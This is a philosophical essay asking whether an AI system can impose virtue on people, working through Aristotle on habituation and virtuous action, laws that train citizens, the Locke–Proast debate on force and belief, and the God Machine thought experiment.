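# The argument that an AI system cannot impose virtue on people

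## What makes an act virtuous, and why that seems to rule out imposing virtue

The argument that an AI system cannot impose virtue on people rests on a claim in Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Aristotle held that doing the right thing is not enough to act virtuously. A person must also know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake and act from a settled character, meaning a stable disposition to feel, judge and choose in a certain way. Designers of AI systems can make good conduct more common by blocking bad options, rearranging menus, offering rewards or building chatbots that argue. If Aristotle was right, any of these methods may produce good conduct that isn't virtuous.

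A virtue in this tradition is an excellence of character, such as courage, justice or temperance (moderation about bodily pleasures). Aristotle thought the virtues were central to *eudaimonia*, usually translated "happiness" or "flourishing". He meant a whole life of activity in accordance with virtue, more than a pleasant state of mind. How far one person can make another good is an old question, and Immanuel Kant denied that anyone can have a duty to perfect someone else. AI raises the question on a new scale. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people who use standalone AI systems each month at more than a billion, and argues that such systems should support human flourishing, including the cultivation of virtue.

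### Aristotle's account

Aristotle held that moral virtue comes from habit. A stone falls by nature, so nobody can train it to rise, even by throwing it up ten thousand times. People are by nature able to receive the virtues, but they acquire them through practice. They become just by doing just acts and brave by standing firm in danger, as they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. Acquiring a character by repeatedly doing the acts that belong to it is called habituation. It can produce bad character as easily as good, just as playing the lyre produces both bad and good players, so a great deal depends on what exactly a person repeats.

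Aristotle takes up a puzzle about this account in the fourth chapter of Book II. If people become just by doing just acts, they would seem to be just already, as anyone who writes grammatically would seem to be a grammarian. He denies this even for grammar, because a person can write a grammatical sentence by chance or "at the suggestion of another". Only someone who writes it out of their own knowledge of grammar is a grammarian. The remark about suggestion matters for AI because AI assistants make suggestions.

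Aristotle then points out another difference between virtue and the arts, which is that the product of an art has its goodness in itself. In *Another Dissimilarity between Moral Virtue and Skills*, Echeñique (2018) imagines an ape that types a faultless English sentence by coincidence. The sentence is as good as any grammarian's. Conduct is different. Suppose a debtor hands a creditor an envelope, believing that it holds a love letter, but it actually holds the money owed. The outcome is just, because the creditor has the money back, but the debtor has hardly acted justly.

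Aristotle sets three conditions on the agent for an act to be done virtuously. The agent must have knowledge, must choose the act and choose it for its own sake, and must act from "a firm and unchangeable character". He says that knowledge is the only condition that matters for possessing an art, but that it has little weight for possessing a virtue, where the other two count for everything. Echeñique illustrates the conditions with a party guest who turns down an enormous chocolate cake. The guest must know that they are refusing cake, rather than think they are avoiding poison. They must judge the refusal good conduct in its own right, so refusing only to please a girlfriend would not count. The refusal must also come from a standing disposition, because otherwise it might be the only right choice they ever make.

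An act that meets all three conditions is virtuous in the strict sense. Conduct that matches what a virtuous person would do but fails at least one condition is conformity. Commentators disagree about these labels. Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, holds that an unjust man who distributes resources fairly to win favour with the powerful performs a genuinely virtuous action, although he does not "act virtuously". Several older commentators call such an action "virtuous" only in a loose or minimal sense. If Hirji is right, an AI system could cause any number of virtuous actions, but the argument still holds for acting virtuously, which Hirji considers the part that belongs to human happiness, because the system could not make anyone act virtuously by bypassing their motives.

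A deeper disagreement is over why Aristotle's conditions matter. Echeñique argues that the agent's knowledge, choice and character are part of what makes a deed good, because Aristotle says a good product is enough in the arts but denies this for conduct. The alternative reading is that the conditions matter only because people who meet them do the right thing more dependably, as when the forced abstainer might eat the cake tomorrow but the temperate guest will not. On that reading, a machine that made everyone's conduct equally dependable would supply all the value of virtue, and the argument about imposing virtue would be correct but unimportant. Echeñique also suspects that Aristotle ranked deeds by degree, with the better ones owing more to the agent. That would leave room for half-virtuous acts, which a strict definition obscures.

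### Choice, practical wisdom and pleasure

For Aristotle, choice (*prohairesis*) requires more than the absence of force. Children and animals act voluntarily, he says, and so do adults who act on the spur of the moment, but none of them is choosing. A person chooses when they have worked out by deliberating what they can do, and desire to do it. An AI system might therefore use no force and still leave a person without a choice in this sense. Advice as such is compatible with choice, though, since Aristotle notes that people ask others to help them deliberate on important questions when they distrust their own judgement.

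Choosing well also requires practical wisdom (*phronesis*), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* connects with an ability to see, on each occasion, which course of action has the best reasons behind it. Rules cannot replace it, because particular cases vary too much. In Book VI Aristotle considers the objection that someone who wants to be good could simply obey a person who has practical wisdom, just as sick people who want to be healthy obey a doctor instead of learning medicine. The same objection fits an AI adviser rather closely.

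Aristotle replies that practical wisdom is worth having even if it produces nothing, since it is the excellence of a part of the soul. It also contributes to happiness by being present and active, as health does to being healthy, rather than from outside, as medicine does. Most importantly, being good requires doing the acts out of choice and for their own sake, which an obedient person may fail to do. This last point repeats the conditions from Book II, so it gives a critic who cares only about results no independent reason to prefer their own judgement to an excellent adviser's. The case against obeying such an adviser has to rely on the claim that exercising judgement is itself part of living well.

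Whether a person enjoys acting well is the outward sign of their character. Of two people who abstain from some bodily pleasure, the one who enjoys abstaining is temperate, and the one who resents it is self-indulgent. A system that recorded only whether they abstained could not tell them apart, although complaints, hesitation or relief might reveal the difference.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

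1. An act is virtuous only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character.
2. To choose an act is to decide on it through one's own deliberation.
3. To impose an act is to bring it about by a cause that bypasses or replaces the person's own choice.
4. Therefore nobody chooses an act that someone else imposes on them, and no imposed act is virtuous.
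5. A virtuous character comes only from virtuous acts.
6. Therefore imposed acts, however often a person repeats them, cannot give that person a virtuous character.
7. An AI system that steers people into good conduct imposes the conduct on them.
8. Therefore such a system can bring about neither virtuous acts nor a virtuous character.

The list contains two conclusions, one about acts (step 4) and one about character (step 6), and the grounds for them are very different. People who hear the slogan "you cannot impose virtue" tend to accept or reject the whole list at once.

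Anyone who accepts Aristotle's conditions and uses "impose" in the sense given must accept the conclusion about acts, because it follows from these definitions. But the conclusion does not apply to a system that leaves a person's choice in place, since such a system does not impose anything. The difficulty therefore lies entirely in step 7, which is a claim about particular systems and is surely false of some of them. For example, a friend who gives good reasons also steers people into good conduct, and nobody calls that imposing.

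The conclusion about character depends on step 5, which cannot be right as it stands. If a virtuous character came only from virtuous acts in the strict sense, and such acts required a virtuous character, nobody could start to become virtuous. Aristotle raises this puzzle himself. He answers that learners do just acts before they are just, and that the inner conditions "result from often doing just and temperate acts". He also accepts that other people, including parents and lawgivers, do much of the early work of forming someone's character, and he claims only that adults are "somehow partly responsible" for their characters. The three conditions also don't mention where a character came from, so if some procedure made a coward brave overnight, the former coward's later acts might satisfy all of them.

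A defender can retreat to a weaker version of step 5. Perhaps learners don't need the firm character but do need the right motive from the beginning, at least now and then. Jimenez, in *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions* (2016), reads Aristotle as holding that learners practise properly only when they act for the sake of the noble, that is, because the act is fine or admirable. This view would explain how practice could end in good motives, since the learner has some from the start. But although a person who lacks a virtue can easily do the right thing under guidance, it is harder to see how they could do it from a virtuous person's motive. Jimenez calls this difficulty the "moral upbringing gap", according to a review of her later book in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2021).

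In *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle* (2022), Hampson thinks that the demand for virtuous motives gets habituation wrong. Hampson argues that people can discover something by doing virtuous acts that they can't discover by watching others, and that this discovery can change what they care about. In an earlier paper, *Aristotle and the necessity of habituation* (2021), Hampson reads the fourth chapter of Book II as a defence of practice itself against people who would reduce virtue to virtuous action.

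It is not obvious from the text which is right. A review of Jimenez's *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that most interpreters think learners at first do virtuous acts without the virtuous motive. It also objects that Jimenez's evidence proves too much. Aristotle lists firmness of character together with good motive among the marks of acting well, so a passage showing that learners have the motive would also show that they have the firmness, and they would have nothing left to learn.

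The difference matters for AI. If Hampson is right, even an act that was somebody else's idea could start a change of character, provided the person really performs it, because only the doer makes the discovery. If Jimenez is right, prompting will help only users who already care a little about doing right. Neither view rules out becoming virtuous after an imposed beginning. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece also contains a warning that applies to AI. Jimenez suggests that learners exercise autonomy by choosing whose opinions to value. The reviewer answers that this is a single choice, and that learners who make no others are unlikely to become autonomous. A user who picks a well-meaning assistant and then does whatever it recommends is in the same position. Only evidence about users can show how often this happens and what it does to them.

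### One apology, three aims

An outsider who wants someone to be a better person may try to produce the good act, the good character, or only the conditions in which good character can form. Suppose Ruth forgot to send a file and told her manager that her colleague Karim had lost it. Her AI assistant, which can read her messages, prompts her to send Karim an honest apology.

If the designers want the act, they have largely succeeded once the message is sent. Karim learns the truth, which Ruth owed him whatever her state of mind, and the argument about virtue gives no reason to think this worthless. Whether Ruth acted virtuously depends on how she came to send it. She may have tapped "send" without reading the draft, in which case she resembles the debtor with the envelope. She may have read it and sent it only as a means of making the reminder go away. Or the prompt may have made her stop,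 think about what Karim was going through and decide that he deserved the truth. Then she chose the apology for its own sake, with the assistant acting as an adviser, and at most she lacks the settled character. The prompt and the message can be identical in all three cases, so inspecting the software alone will not always show whether it imposed anything.

Now suppose the designers want Ruth to become honest, and the assistant goes on prompting her for a year. She sends thirty apologies. Better evidence of honesty than that number would be whether she owns up when the assistant is off, and whether she still resents doing so. She also needs the practical wisdom to see for herself when an apology is due and when one would only burden the other person. Aristotle's remark about lyre-players is relevant here, since Ruth may have spent the year practising how to approve drafts, and so have become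 good at that instead. But she might also notice something new about honesty in Karim's relief at the first apology, and begin to want to be honest.

To find out, researchers would have to follow people like Ruth over time and, ideally, withdraw the prompts. Laukkonen and colleagues ask for similar long-term studies, which would track whether an AI system helps its users grow or makes them dependent on it. They propose to count a system as successful when it helps a user finish a task while building the skills to do it alone later. Current benchmarks for flourishing are poorly suited to detecting character because, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, they mostly score answers to single questions.

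Designers who aim only at the conditions for virtue would intervene less. The assistant might show Ruth her message to the manager next to the record of what happened to the file, or hold an accusing message for ten minutes before sending it. Her employer could stop punishing people who admit mistakes. These measures leave the choice to her, so the argument against imposing virtue does not apply to them. But Ruth may spend the ten minutes making the lie more convincing, and then Karim would not get his apology. The boundary between creating conditions and producing the act is also unclear. An assistant that kept showing her Karim's unhappy messages until she gave in would be producing the act.

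### The argument as people now make it about AI

*The Model and the Tree* is an essay on AI from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains people who build AI for human flourishing. Its title comes from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that human nature is not a machine to build after a model but a tree that must grow by its own inward forces. The essay combines Mill with Aristotle on habituation and practical wisdom, and concludes that nobody can optimise flourishing from outside, because flourishing is a process, requires people to direct their own lives, and must be maintained solely from within. On this view, software that made every right choice for a person might give them a pleasant life, but the life would not be theirs in the sense that matters.

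Cosmos Institute considers the reply that the fault lies in badly chosen objectives. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has proposed machines that aim to realise human values, start out uncertain what those values are, and learn about them from people's behaviour. The institute answers that behaviour shows who people have been, not who they are trying to become, and that earlier optimisation may already have shaped it. To the objection that all tools assist people, it responds by asking whether the assistance extends a person's deliberation, as a map does, or replaces it, as a chatbot does when it decides for them. It concedes that AI may help people live more wisely if they still deliberate for themselves.

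This argument is broader than the one from Aristotle's conditions, and in places weaker. If flourishing is an activity, nobody can do it on another's behalf, but others may still be able to increase it, just as a good teacher and a decent floor can get people to dance more. The claim that flourishing must come solely from within also goes beyond Aristotle, who thought happiness needed external goods such as friends and some wealth, and outsiders can plainly provide some of those. The argument still supports a narrower claim, close to the conclusion about acts, that a system cannot make a person's choice for them and have it remain their own. The institute's own concession fits this narrower claim better than it fits the institute's main one.

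Laukkonen and colleagues, whose affiliations include Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, also oppose imposition, but on the moral ground that it is paternalistic. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce the goals. Their objection would hold even if imposition worked perfectly. By contrast, the claim that virtue cannot be imposed does not, by itself, give a reason to object to a system that imposes only good conduct.

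Another recent proposal, *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), would give AI systems a quasi-religious worldview. It treats flourishing as conditions for an AI to protect, including that people form their own commitments. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses flourishing metrics as success criteria for AI. Such metrics have some use on Aristotle's account, since health, friendship and money all affect how well a life goes. To measure virtue, they would also need to cover people's reasons and what people enjoy or resent doing, because a count of good deeds would credit Ruth with thirty honest apologies even if she had never read one.

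## Laws that train citizens to be good

The most serious counterexample to the argument comes from Aristotle himself. Near the start of Book II, shortly before he sets out his three conditions for acting virtuously, he says that "legislators make the citizens good by forming habits in them". He adds that every legislator wants to do this, and that good constitutions differ from bad ones in whether they succeed. Legislators work largely through commands and penalties. If Aristotle is right, people can acquire a virtuous character through acts that someone else made them do, and the argument's conclusion about character (step 6) is false.

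Aristotle returns to legislation in Book X, chapter 9 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. But in Book VI he says that people can do everything the law orders without being just, and in Book III he denies that citizens who face danger because of penalties and honours are truly brave. Any defence of his remark about legislators has to be consistent with these passages too.

### What obedience amounts to

In chapter X.9, Aristotle says that arguments alone are not enough to make people good. They can encourage young people who already love what is noble, but they have little effect on most people, who follow their passions and avoid wrongdoing only because they fear punishment. Most people have "not even a conception of what is noble", because they have never experienced it. He says habit must first prepare the mind for teaching, as a farmer prepares soil for seed.

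Aristotle wants laws to fix how children are brought up and how they spend their time, so that they form good habits. Most people find a temperate life unpleasant, especially when they are young, but it stops being painful once it is customary. Adults need laws too, because they have to keep practising what they learned and because most of them respond better to penalties than to arguments. The law has the force to compel people, which a father's orders lack, and it is also a rule that comes from "a sort of practical wisdom and reason". People hate anyone who opposes their impulses, even rightly, but they don't resent a law in the same way.

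Aristotle's claims in this chapter are easy to overstate. He expects laws to govern how children are raised, keep adults in practice and restrain those who care only for pleasure. He reports the view that a bad man is "corrected by pain like a beast of burden" and that the city should banish anyone incurable, but he attributes it to other people and moves on with "however that may be". Such punishment may control a person's behaviour, but there is little reason to expect it to make him just. The evidence that laws can make people good lies mainly in what Aristotle says about upbringing. Even with every good influence in place, he writes, perhaps we must be content with "some tincture of virtue".

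In Book VI, chapter 12 of the Nicomachean Ethics, Aristotle says that some people who do just acts are not yet just, such as those who obey the law unwillingly, unknowingly, or for some reason beyond the acts themselves. They may do everything a good man should, but this is only conformity.

An obedient citizen may still be acting by choice, however. In Book III Aristotle reserves the word "compulsory" for cases in which the person contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm acts under pressure, but the movement starts in him and the act is worth choosing at the time, so Aristotle counts it as closer to voluntary. Someone who pays a tax because of the penalty for evasion is in much the same position, since they have thought about it and decided to pay. They fall short of virtue because they chose to pay to avoid the penalty, not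 because paying was fair.

A legal threat therefore usually gives people a poor reason for a good choice, rather than imposing conduct in the strict sense. This helps the lawgiver, because people can later find a better reason for doing the same thing. Small children are a harder case for the argument, since they do not yet choose in Aristotle's sense and adults decide for them. Bringing up a three-year-old imposes conduct if anything does, although one could quibble that the child had no choice to replace. All virtuous adults began with this kind of upbringing.

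In Book III, chapter 8, Aristotle describes intermediate steps between acting from fear and acting from virtue. He lists five states that people mistake for courage, beginning with that of citizens who face danger because of legal penalties, reproaches and honours. He thinks this state most closely resembles real courage, because these citizens act from a sense of shame and a desire for honour, which is noble. His example is Hector in the *Iliad*, who dreads what his comrade Polydamas will say. He ranks soldiers lower when their officers flog them for running or line them up with a ditch behind them, because these soldiers are avoiding pain rather than disgrace. Aristotle concludes that a man ought to be courageous because it is noble, not because he is compelled.

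Aristotle offers some evidence that training in honour can keep soldiers fighting when skill does not. Professional soldiers are confident because of their experience, but they are the first to run when outnumbered. Citizen troops stood their ground and died at the temple of Hermes because they thought it base to flee. The comparison leaves out anyone with real courage, though, and it doesn't show what the citizens would have done if nobody had been watching.

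Aristotle also says in the chapter that some people face danger out of rage, and that this state becomes real courage when deliberate purpose and the right motive are added to it. Although he says this only about rage, it shows that he thought a person could turn an imitation of a virtue into the virtue itself by adding what was missing.

### From fear to choice

A greengrocer might give correct weight because inspectors fine shops that don't. Scholars agree that she begins by conforming to the law, but they disagree about what must happen next for her to become good.

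The most influential account, Burnyeat's *Aristotle on learning to be good* (1980), relies on Aristotle's distinction between "the that" and "the because". Someone who has "the that" knows that certain acts are just or noble, and someone who also has "the because" understands why, which takes practical wisdom. Aristotle says that people grasp some starting points by induction, some by perception and some by habituation, and Burnyeat argues that people learn which acts are noble by habituation. A learner takes it on trust that sharing is just, shares things under guidance, and discovers that it is true. The judgement becomes their own when they have learned to love such acts for what they are, and so to take pleasure in them.

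On this account, the fine gets the greengrocer to practise fair dealing often enough to find out what it is like. She goes from being compelled to deal fairly to choosing it when she starts to enjoy it because it is fair, even if she cannot yet explain what is good about it.

Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, doubts that pleasure can lead people to want virtuous acts for their own sake. Curzer divides virtue into five components: identifying virtuous acts, understanding why they are virtuous, wanting them for their own sake, and having settled dispositions both to act and to feel well. Practice helps with action and teaching supplies the understanding, but the wanting still has to be explained. Curzer points out that learners mostly have the wrong tastes, so a person who loves money too much will not enjoy giving away the right amount. And if learners did enjoy just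 acts as just people do, they would already be choosing them for their own sake, so the enjoyment could not explain the choice. Aristotle admits that courage is often painful, and pleasant only insofar as it achieves its end.

A defender of Burnyeat could reply that a small pleasure is enough to begin with. The greengrocer may mind the lost profit and still like being able to look her customers in the eye. Curzer answers that the act has to be pleasant on the whole, but it isn't obvious why. Running is unpleasant on the whole for weeks, yet some people come to love it for something they noticed on the second day. The point about circularity is more troubling, since it is unclear what the greengrocer could enjoy at that stage if she didn't already care a little about fairness.

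Curzer proposes that people improve through pain instead. At first they do the right thing because they fear punishment. Some then internalise the punishment and feel shame at wrongdoing even when nobody will catch them. They now choose good acts for their own sake, but they are still poor judges of which acts are good, and they learn this through shame at particular mistakes. Regret at having given in to temptation leads them to act well regularly, and perhaps in time to feel as they should. Finally, they are taught why good acts are good. On his account, people move from being compelled to choosing early in the process, when the greengrocer would be ashamed to cheat even on a day without inspectors.

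This sequence fits X.9, where only fear moves most people, and the chapter on courage, where disgrace ranks above pain. Its weak point is the word "internalise", which names the change without explaining it. Someone who pays fines for cheating might conclude that cheating is expensive, but never that it is shameful. Experiments on rewards raise a similar doubt about payments. Aristotle's citizens face reproach as well as penalties, and I suspect, as many parents do, that the reproach causes most of the change.

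*The Fabric of Character* (Sherman, 1989) rejects the view that habituation has a mindless stage followed by a rational one. *Does Aristotle believe that habituation is only for children?* (Sanderse, 2018) reports that Sherman finds this view in Burnyeat and complains that it makes the passage to maturity mysterious. She argues that if the process ends in practical wisdom, learners must exercise something like it throughout. Practice is then a series of attempts in which the learner notices what went wrong and adjusts. The criticism seems a little harsh on Burnyeat, who treats doing just acts as a way of coming to know something. But it does change the answer about the greengrocer. She gradually comes to choose acts that were once compelled, for instance when she wonders whether to mention that the melons are bruised, which no inspector will ever check.

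Sherman's account applies less well to a shopkeeper who gets a penalty notice from an inspector than to a child whose parent explains things. Sanderse is sympathetic to the account but thinks she stretches the word "critical". Harley goes further in *The Goal of Habituation in Aristotle*, defending a "neo-mechanical" account against scholars who think habituation must already teach people to recognise noble acts and enjoy their nobility. If Harley is right, laws have less to accomplish, and more is left to whatever comes after habituation. By contrast, *Aristotle on the nature of ethos and ethismos* argues that it is misleading to call habituation "non-rational" at all.

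The kind of habit matters as well. Sanderse describes the philosopher of education Ben Spiecker's distinction between single-track and multi-track habits. Toilet training produces a single-track habit, which is much the same on every occasion and fairly closed to reflection. A child who learns to comfort others has a multi-track habit, which varies with the case and stays open to reasons. Inspectors are good at producing single-track habits. They can keep the greengrocer's scales accurate by checking them every month for twenty years without making the greengrocer any more interested in justice.

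Zena Hitz, in *Aristotle on Law and Moral Education* (2012), attributes the difference to the laws themselves. On her reading, Aristotle recognises a defective kind of public education, practised in Sparta, that produces civic courage and similar imitations of virtue, and a better kind that trains people to take pleasure in the right things. He thought the better kind very rare, if it existed anywhere. This reading largely removes the apparent contradiction, because the chapter on courage describes what ordinary laws achieve, while the remark in Book II describes what legislators are trying to achieve. However, it leaves Aristotle with hardly any actual city to cite as proof that the better kind works.

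Sparta is poor evidence that laws can make citizens good. VoegelinView's *Aristotelian Pluralism and Diversity* recalls Aristotle's complaint in the *Politics* that Spartan training made citizens "bestial and coarse", and adds that Sparta's leaders never tried to find out whether the training made citizens brave. The article concludes that parents can form a child's inner motives while political authority has to rely on coercion. That distinction seems too sharp. The laws Aristotle wants in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.9 govern how parents and teachers bring children up, so a legislator can shape a child's motives through people who love the child, with little need for threats.

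In all of these accounts, the law gets people to act well, but pleasure, shame or reflection then has to make them care about doing so. A defender of the argument can fairly say that nobody has imposed virtue on the greengrocer, even if she becomes just, but this may not matter to a legislator. Suppose that a third of the children who grew up under good laws became just adults, and almost none of the children who grew up without them did. The laws would then be producing virtue in the sense that matters for policy, even though no statute had made any particular person just. The conclusion about character is false if it means that compelled practice cannot lead to virtue, and true but much less interesting if it means that compelled practice is never enough.

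### Locke and Proast on force and belief

Philosophers debated very similar reasoning in a seventeenth-century dispute about religion. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), John Locke argued that governments should not use force to save souls. A magistrate can use only outward force, but true religion consists in inward persuasion, and the understanding "cannot be compelled to the belief of anything by outward force". Threats work by giving people a reason to decide differently, but nobody can believe a doctrine just by deciding to. A fine can therefore make a dissenter attend church, but it cannot make the dissenter believe the sermon.

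Locke's argument against forcing belief resembles the argument about virtue, since in both cases pressure seems to change only outward behavior. But Locke thought force was useless because people cannot choose what they believe, whereas Aristotle's conditions for virtue require a person to choose an act for the right reason, and a threat supplies a different one.

Jonas Proast, an Anglican clergyman at Oxford, answered Locke in 1690. He conceded that force cannot produce belief directly, but argued that it might do so "indirectly and at a distance", by making people consider reasons they would otherwise ignore. He thought that people often hold to a false religion out of carelessness, prejudice or loyalty to their families, and that moderate penalties could make them stop and examine it, after which the reasons would persuade them.

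Locke wrote two long replies, in 1690 and 1692, and began a third. He pointed out that the penalties Proast defended fell on dissenters whether or not they had considered the matter, so a dissenter who had studied theology for twenty years would be punished while a churchgoer who had never thought about it would be spared. Since the penalties ended as soon as the dissenter came to church, they rewarded attendance rather than thought. Locke also observed that every magistrate believes his own religion is the true one, so if Proast's principle justified penalties in England, Catholic rulers could use it equally against Protestants.

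In *Locke: Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron sided with Proast on the central point of the dispute. We can't decide what to believe, but we can decide what to read, whom to listen to and how long to think, and these choices affect our beliefs. A government can use threats to influence those choices. If it bans some books and makes people study others, it may have sincere believers within a generation, so persecution aimed at belief need not be irrational. Waldron did not think this made persecution acceptable. He complained that Locke's argument was aimed at persecutors and their choice of means, and barely dealt with the wrong done to their victims.

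Waldron seems right about what force can do. Locke's replies are good, but they fall far short of showing that penalties cannot work. They show that penalties are poorly targeted and that the people who impose them can be mistaken.

Proast's reply also applies to virtue, where it is stronger in one respect. When the law forces people to deal honestly, they are already doing the kind of thing a just person does and may learn from it directly, whereas people forced to listen to a sermon still have to find it convincing. If Aristotle is right about habituation, forcing people to practise virtue is more likely to change their character than forcing them to listen is to change their beliefs.

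In another respect, virtue is harder to impose than belief. A belief that someone reaches by weighing reasons is sincere even if a fine made them start weighing them. But to be virtuous, the greengrocer has to give correct weight because it is fair, and as long as the inspectors keep coming, she has a second motive for doing so. She may not know which motive moves her, and the inspectors certainly don't. The obvious way to find out is to stop inspecting, but a sensible government will hesitate to do that because her customers need correct weight whatever her motives are.

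Locke's complaint about aim applies here. Officials can observe weights much more easily than reasons, so a law tends to reward the easiest behaviour that satisfies an inspector. His complaint about error applies too, since a legislator with mistaken ideas about virtue will train people in those mistakes. Both are good reasons for caution. But like Locke, anyone who opposes moral training by law or software only because they think it cannot succeed has no objection to the cases in which it does.

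### Whether an AI system is like a lawgiver or a parent

An AI system that prompts, checks and corrects people might be meant to do what Aristotle's legislator does. The comparison is closest when the users are children, because they have no settled character yet and adults already make most of their decisions. A tutoring system that a parent or school supervises would be one more part of the upbringing that children need anyway. But Aristotle thinks a father's instructions have influence because his children begin with a natural affection for him and a readiness to obey, and an AI system couldn't easily inspire either.

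Aristotle thinks it hard, if not impossible, to argue people out of traits they have had for a long time. Sanderse shows that Aristotle meant habituation for adults too, since he says they must keep practising what they learned. But Sanderse concludes that habituation is particularly useful to people who are already virtuous and want to improve. If so, an assistant that encourages good conduct would mostly help users who already care about it. Other users would need pressure, but they can close an ordinary consumer assistant if they dislike it. A system run by an employer or a government is different, because the employer or government can penalise people who don't comply.

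It is also unclear whether people would resent such a system. Aristotle observes that we hate individuals who oppose our impulses, but not laws that do so. He doesn't explain why. Perhaps a law offends less because it applies to everybody and already existed. An assistant that enforced one published rule for a whole office might share that advantage, but one that reproached a particular person about a particular message would look more like an interfering colleague.

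An AI system might do better than laws in one way, because it can adjust to each person and still reach millions of them. Legislators have to write general rules. Aristotle notes that private education is more precise than public education, just as rest and fasting suit most people with a fever but not all, and a boxing teacher doesn't teach all his pupils the same style.

The same precision can leave people with less to work out for themselves. Aristotle wanted laws to cover the whole of life, so an AI system's guidance isn't objectionable merely because it never ends. But the law about weights settles one matter and leaves the greengrocer to decide what she owes a customer who has misread a price, or a supplier who has undercharged her. An assistant that advised her on each of these would treat her more as a parent treats a small child. Unlike a good parent, who expects to stop, a company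 that charges a monthly subscription has some reason to keep advising her.

At the end of X.9 Aristotle turns to who is fit to train citizens through laws. He criticises the sophists, the professional teachers of his day, for thinking it easy to legislate by collecting well-regarded laws and picking out the best. He says that picking them out is the difficult part and takes experience, just as medicine takes more than textbooks. One could raise the same doubt about a language model that learned about morality from a vast collection of texts. The doubt isn't conclusive, because developers also train these models on feedback about their answers, which is a sort of experience. But that feedback mostly shows what people approve of when they read an answer, not how they live afterwards, which a legislator would want to know.

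Neither comparison fits most adults very well. An assistant usually has no penalties of its own and no claim on the user's affection, and the user has not helped make its rules the way a citizen of a Greek city could help make laws. An adult who asks an assistant to help them become more honest, and who can dismiss it, is more like someone who hires Aristotle's boxing teacher. The pupil has already decided to learn to box, though the teacher can choose the exercises and insist on them.

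## A machine that blocks wrongdoing

People can break a law, so those who obey it have usually decided to. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom, and the God Machine*, the philosophers Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a computer, the God Machine, that would take this decision away. Their story is set in 2050, when scientists can read and control individual neurons from a distance. The machine monitors the thoughts, desires and intentions of everyone on Earth, and can change them within nanoseconds without anybody noticing.

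The machine rarely intervenes. It allows small lies and infidelity, and acts only when someone intends to do something gravely wrong, such as murder or rape, and is certain to go through with it. The would-be murderer then "changes his mind". He feels revulsion at the idea of killing, attributes it to his moral education and never learns that the machine intervened. The machine prevents only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons have closed as a result.

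Savulescu and Persson favour moral enhancement, which means improving people's moral motives and judgement, with drugs if necessary. They imagined the machine to test the objection that this would destroy freedom. They don't count the machine as moral enhancement, because it replaces a bad intention with an acceptable one without making the person any better.

### The people it stops and the people it doesn't

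Suppose Martin is on his way to poison his business partner when the machine changes his mind and he turns back. He knows that he is going home without having killed anyone, so he arguably meets Aristotle's condition of knowledge, although he is wrong about why he turned back. He does not meet the other two conditions. He had decided to kill his partner and the machine replaced that decision, so going home was not his choice. Nor did it come from a settled character, since he may try again next week. This is about as clear as a case of imposed conduct can be, and the conclusion about acts (step 4) applies to it without qualification.

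It is also hard to see how Martin could improve through practice, as Aristotle's citizens might under good laws. A shopkeeper who deals fairly to avoid a fine still has to weigh the goods and face the customer, whereas Martin has only walked home. He might come to think of himself as someone who could never kill, but he would be basing that belief on behavior the machine caused.

Elena is different. She looks after a rich, bad-tempered father, and one night she considers giving him too many sleeping pills. She thinks it over and puts the bottle back, because his life is not hers to take. The machine is monitoring her and would stop her if she tried, but it doesn't have to. She knows what she is doing, reaches the decision through her own deliberation, and makes it for the right reason. If she reliably acts this way, she seems to meet all three conditions.

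Most people never pick up the bottle. They don't choose to refrain from murder, because it doesn't occur to them. Their character shows in how they treat relatives and colleagues from day to day, which the machine doesn't interfere with.

### Whether an unused power removes choice

The bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, gives a reason to doubt that Elena has acted virtuously. He starts from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". People can know what is good and still not do it, and Harris thinks freedom lies in that gap. He argues that without the freedom to fall, good conduct cannot be a choice, and so cannot be virtuous.

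But the word "must" covers two situations. One person cannot torture a child because something would stop her, and another because she couldn't bring herself to do it. Savulescu and Persson point out that people like the second are no less free than those who sometimes do wrong. Aristotle would go further, since someone who was always likely to do wrong would not have a settled character. Harris's remark can therefore be true only of external obstacles.

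Savulescu and Persson borrow an argument from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to show that an external obstacle need not matter either. In a 1969 paper, Frankfurt attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu 2016) adapts his example. You weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would have forced that decision if you had been about to decide otherwise, but it never activated. Credit depends on what actually led to the decision, and you decided for exactly the reasons that would have moved someone without the mechanism, so it is hard to see why you should get less credit.

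Harris answers that living with such a machine is like being in a room without knowing that the door is locked. You may not want to leave, but you aren't free to. Persson and Savulescu reply that you reason the same way whether or not the door is locked, so you stay freely. They add a case in which you could try the door but don't bother, because you want to stay. They think it would be peculiar if whether you stayed freely depended on a lock that you freely chose not to test.

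John Locke, who used the same example in the seventeenth century, concluded that the man in the room stays willingly but is not at liberty. That seems the better verdict, but it doesn't help Harris much, because Aristotle's conditions require Elena to spare her father willingly and for the right reason, and don't obviously require that she be able to do otherwise.

A passage in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* poses a bigger problem. Aristotle says there that we choose among things in our power, and that where acting is in our power, so is not acting. With the machine running, killing her father is not in Elena's power, so perhaps sparing him isn't either. A defender could answer that Aristotle cared about where an action starts, and that Elena's restraint starts in her. This reading is reasonable, but it attributes to Aristotle a view on a kind of case he never considered.

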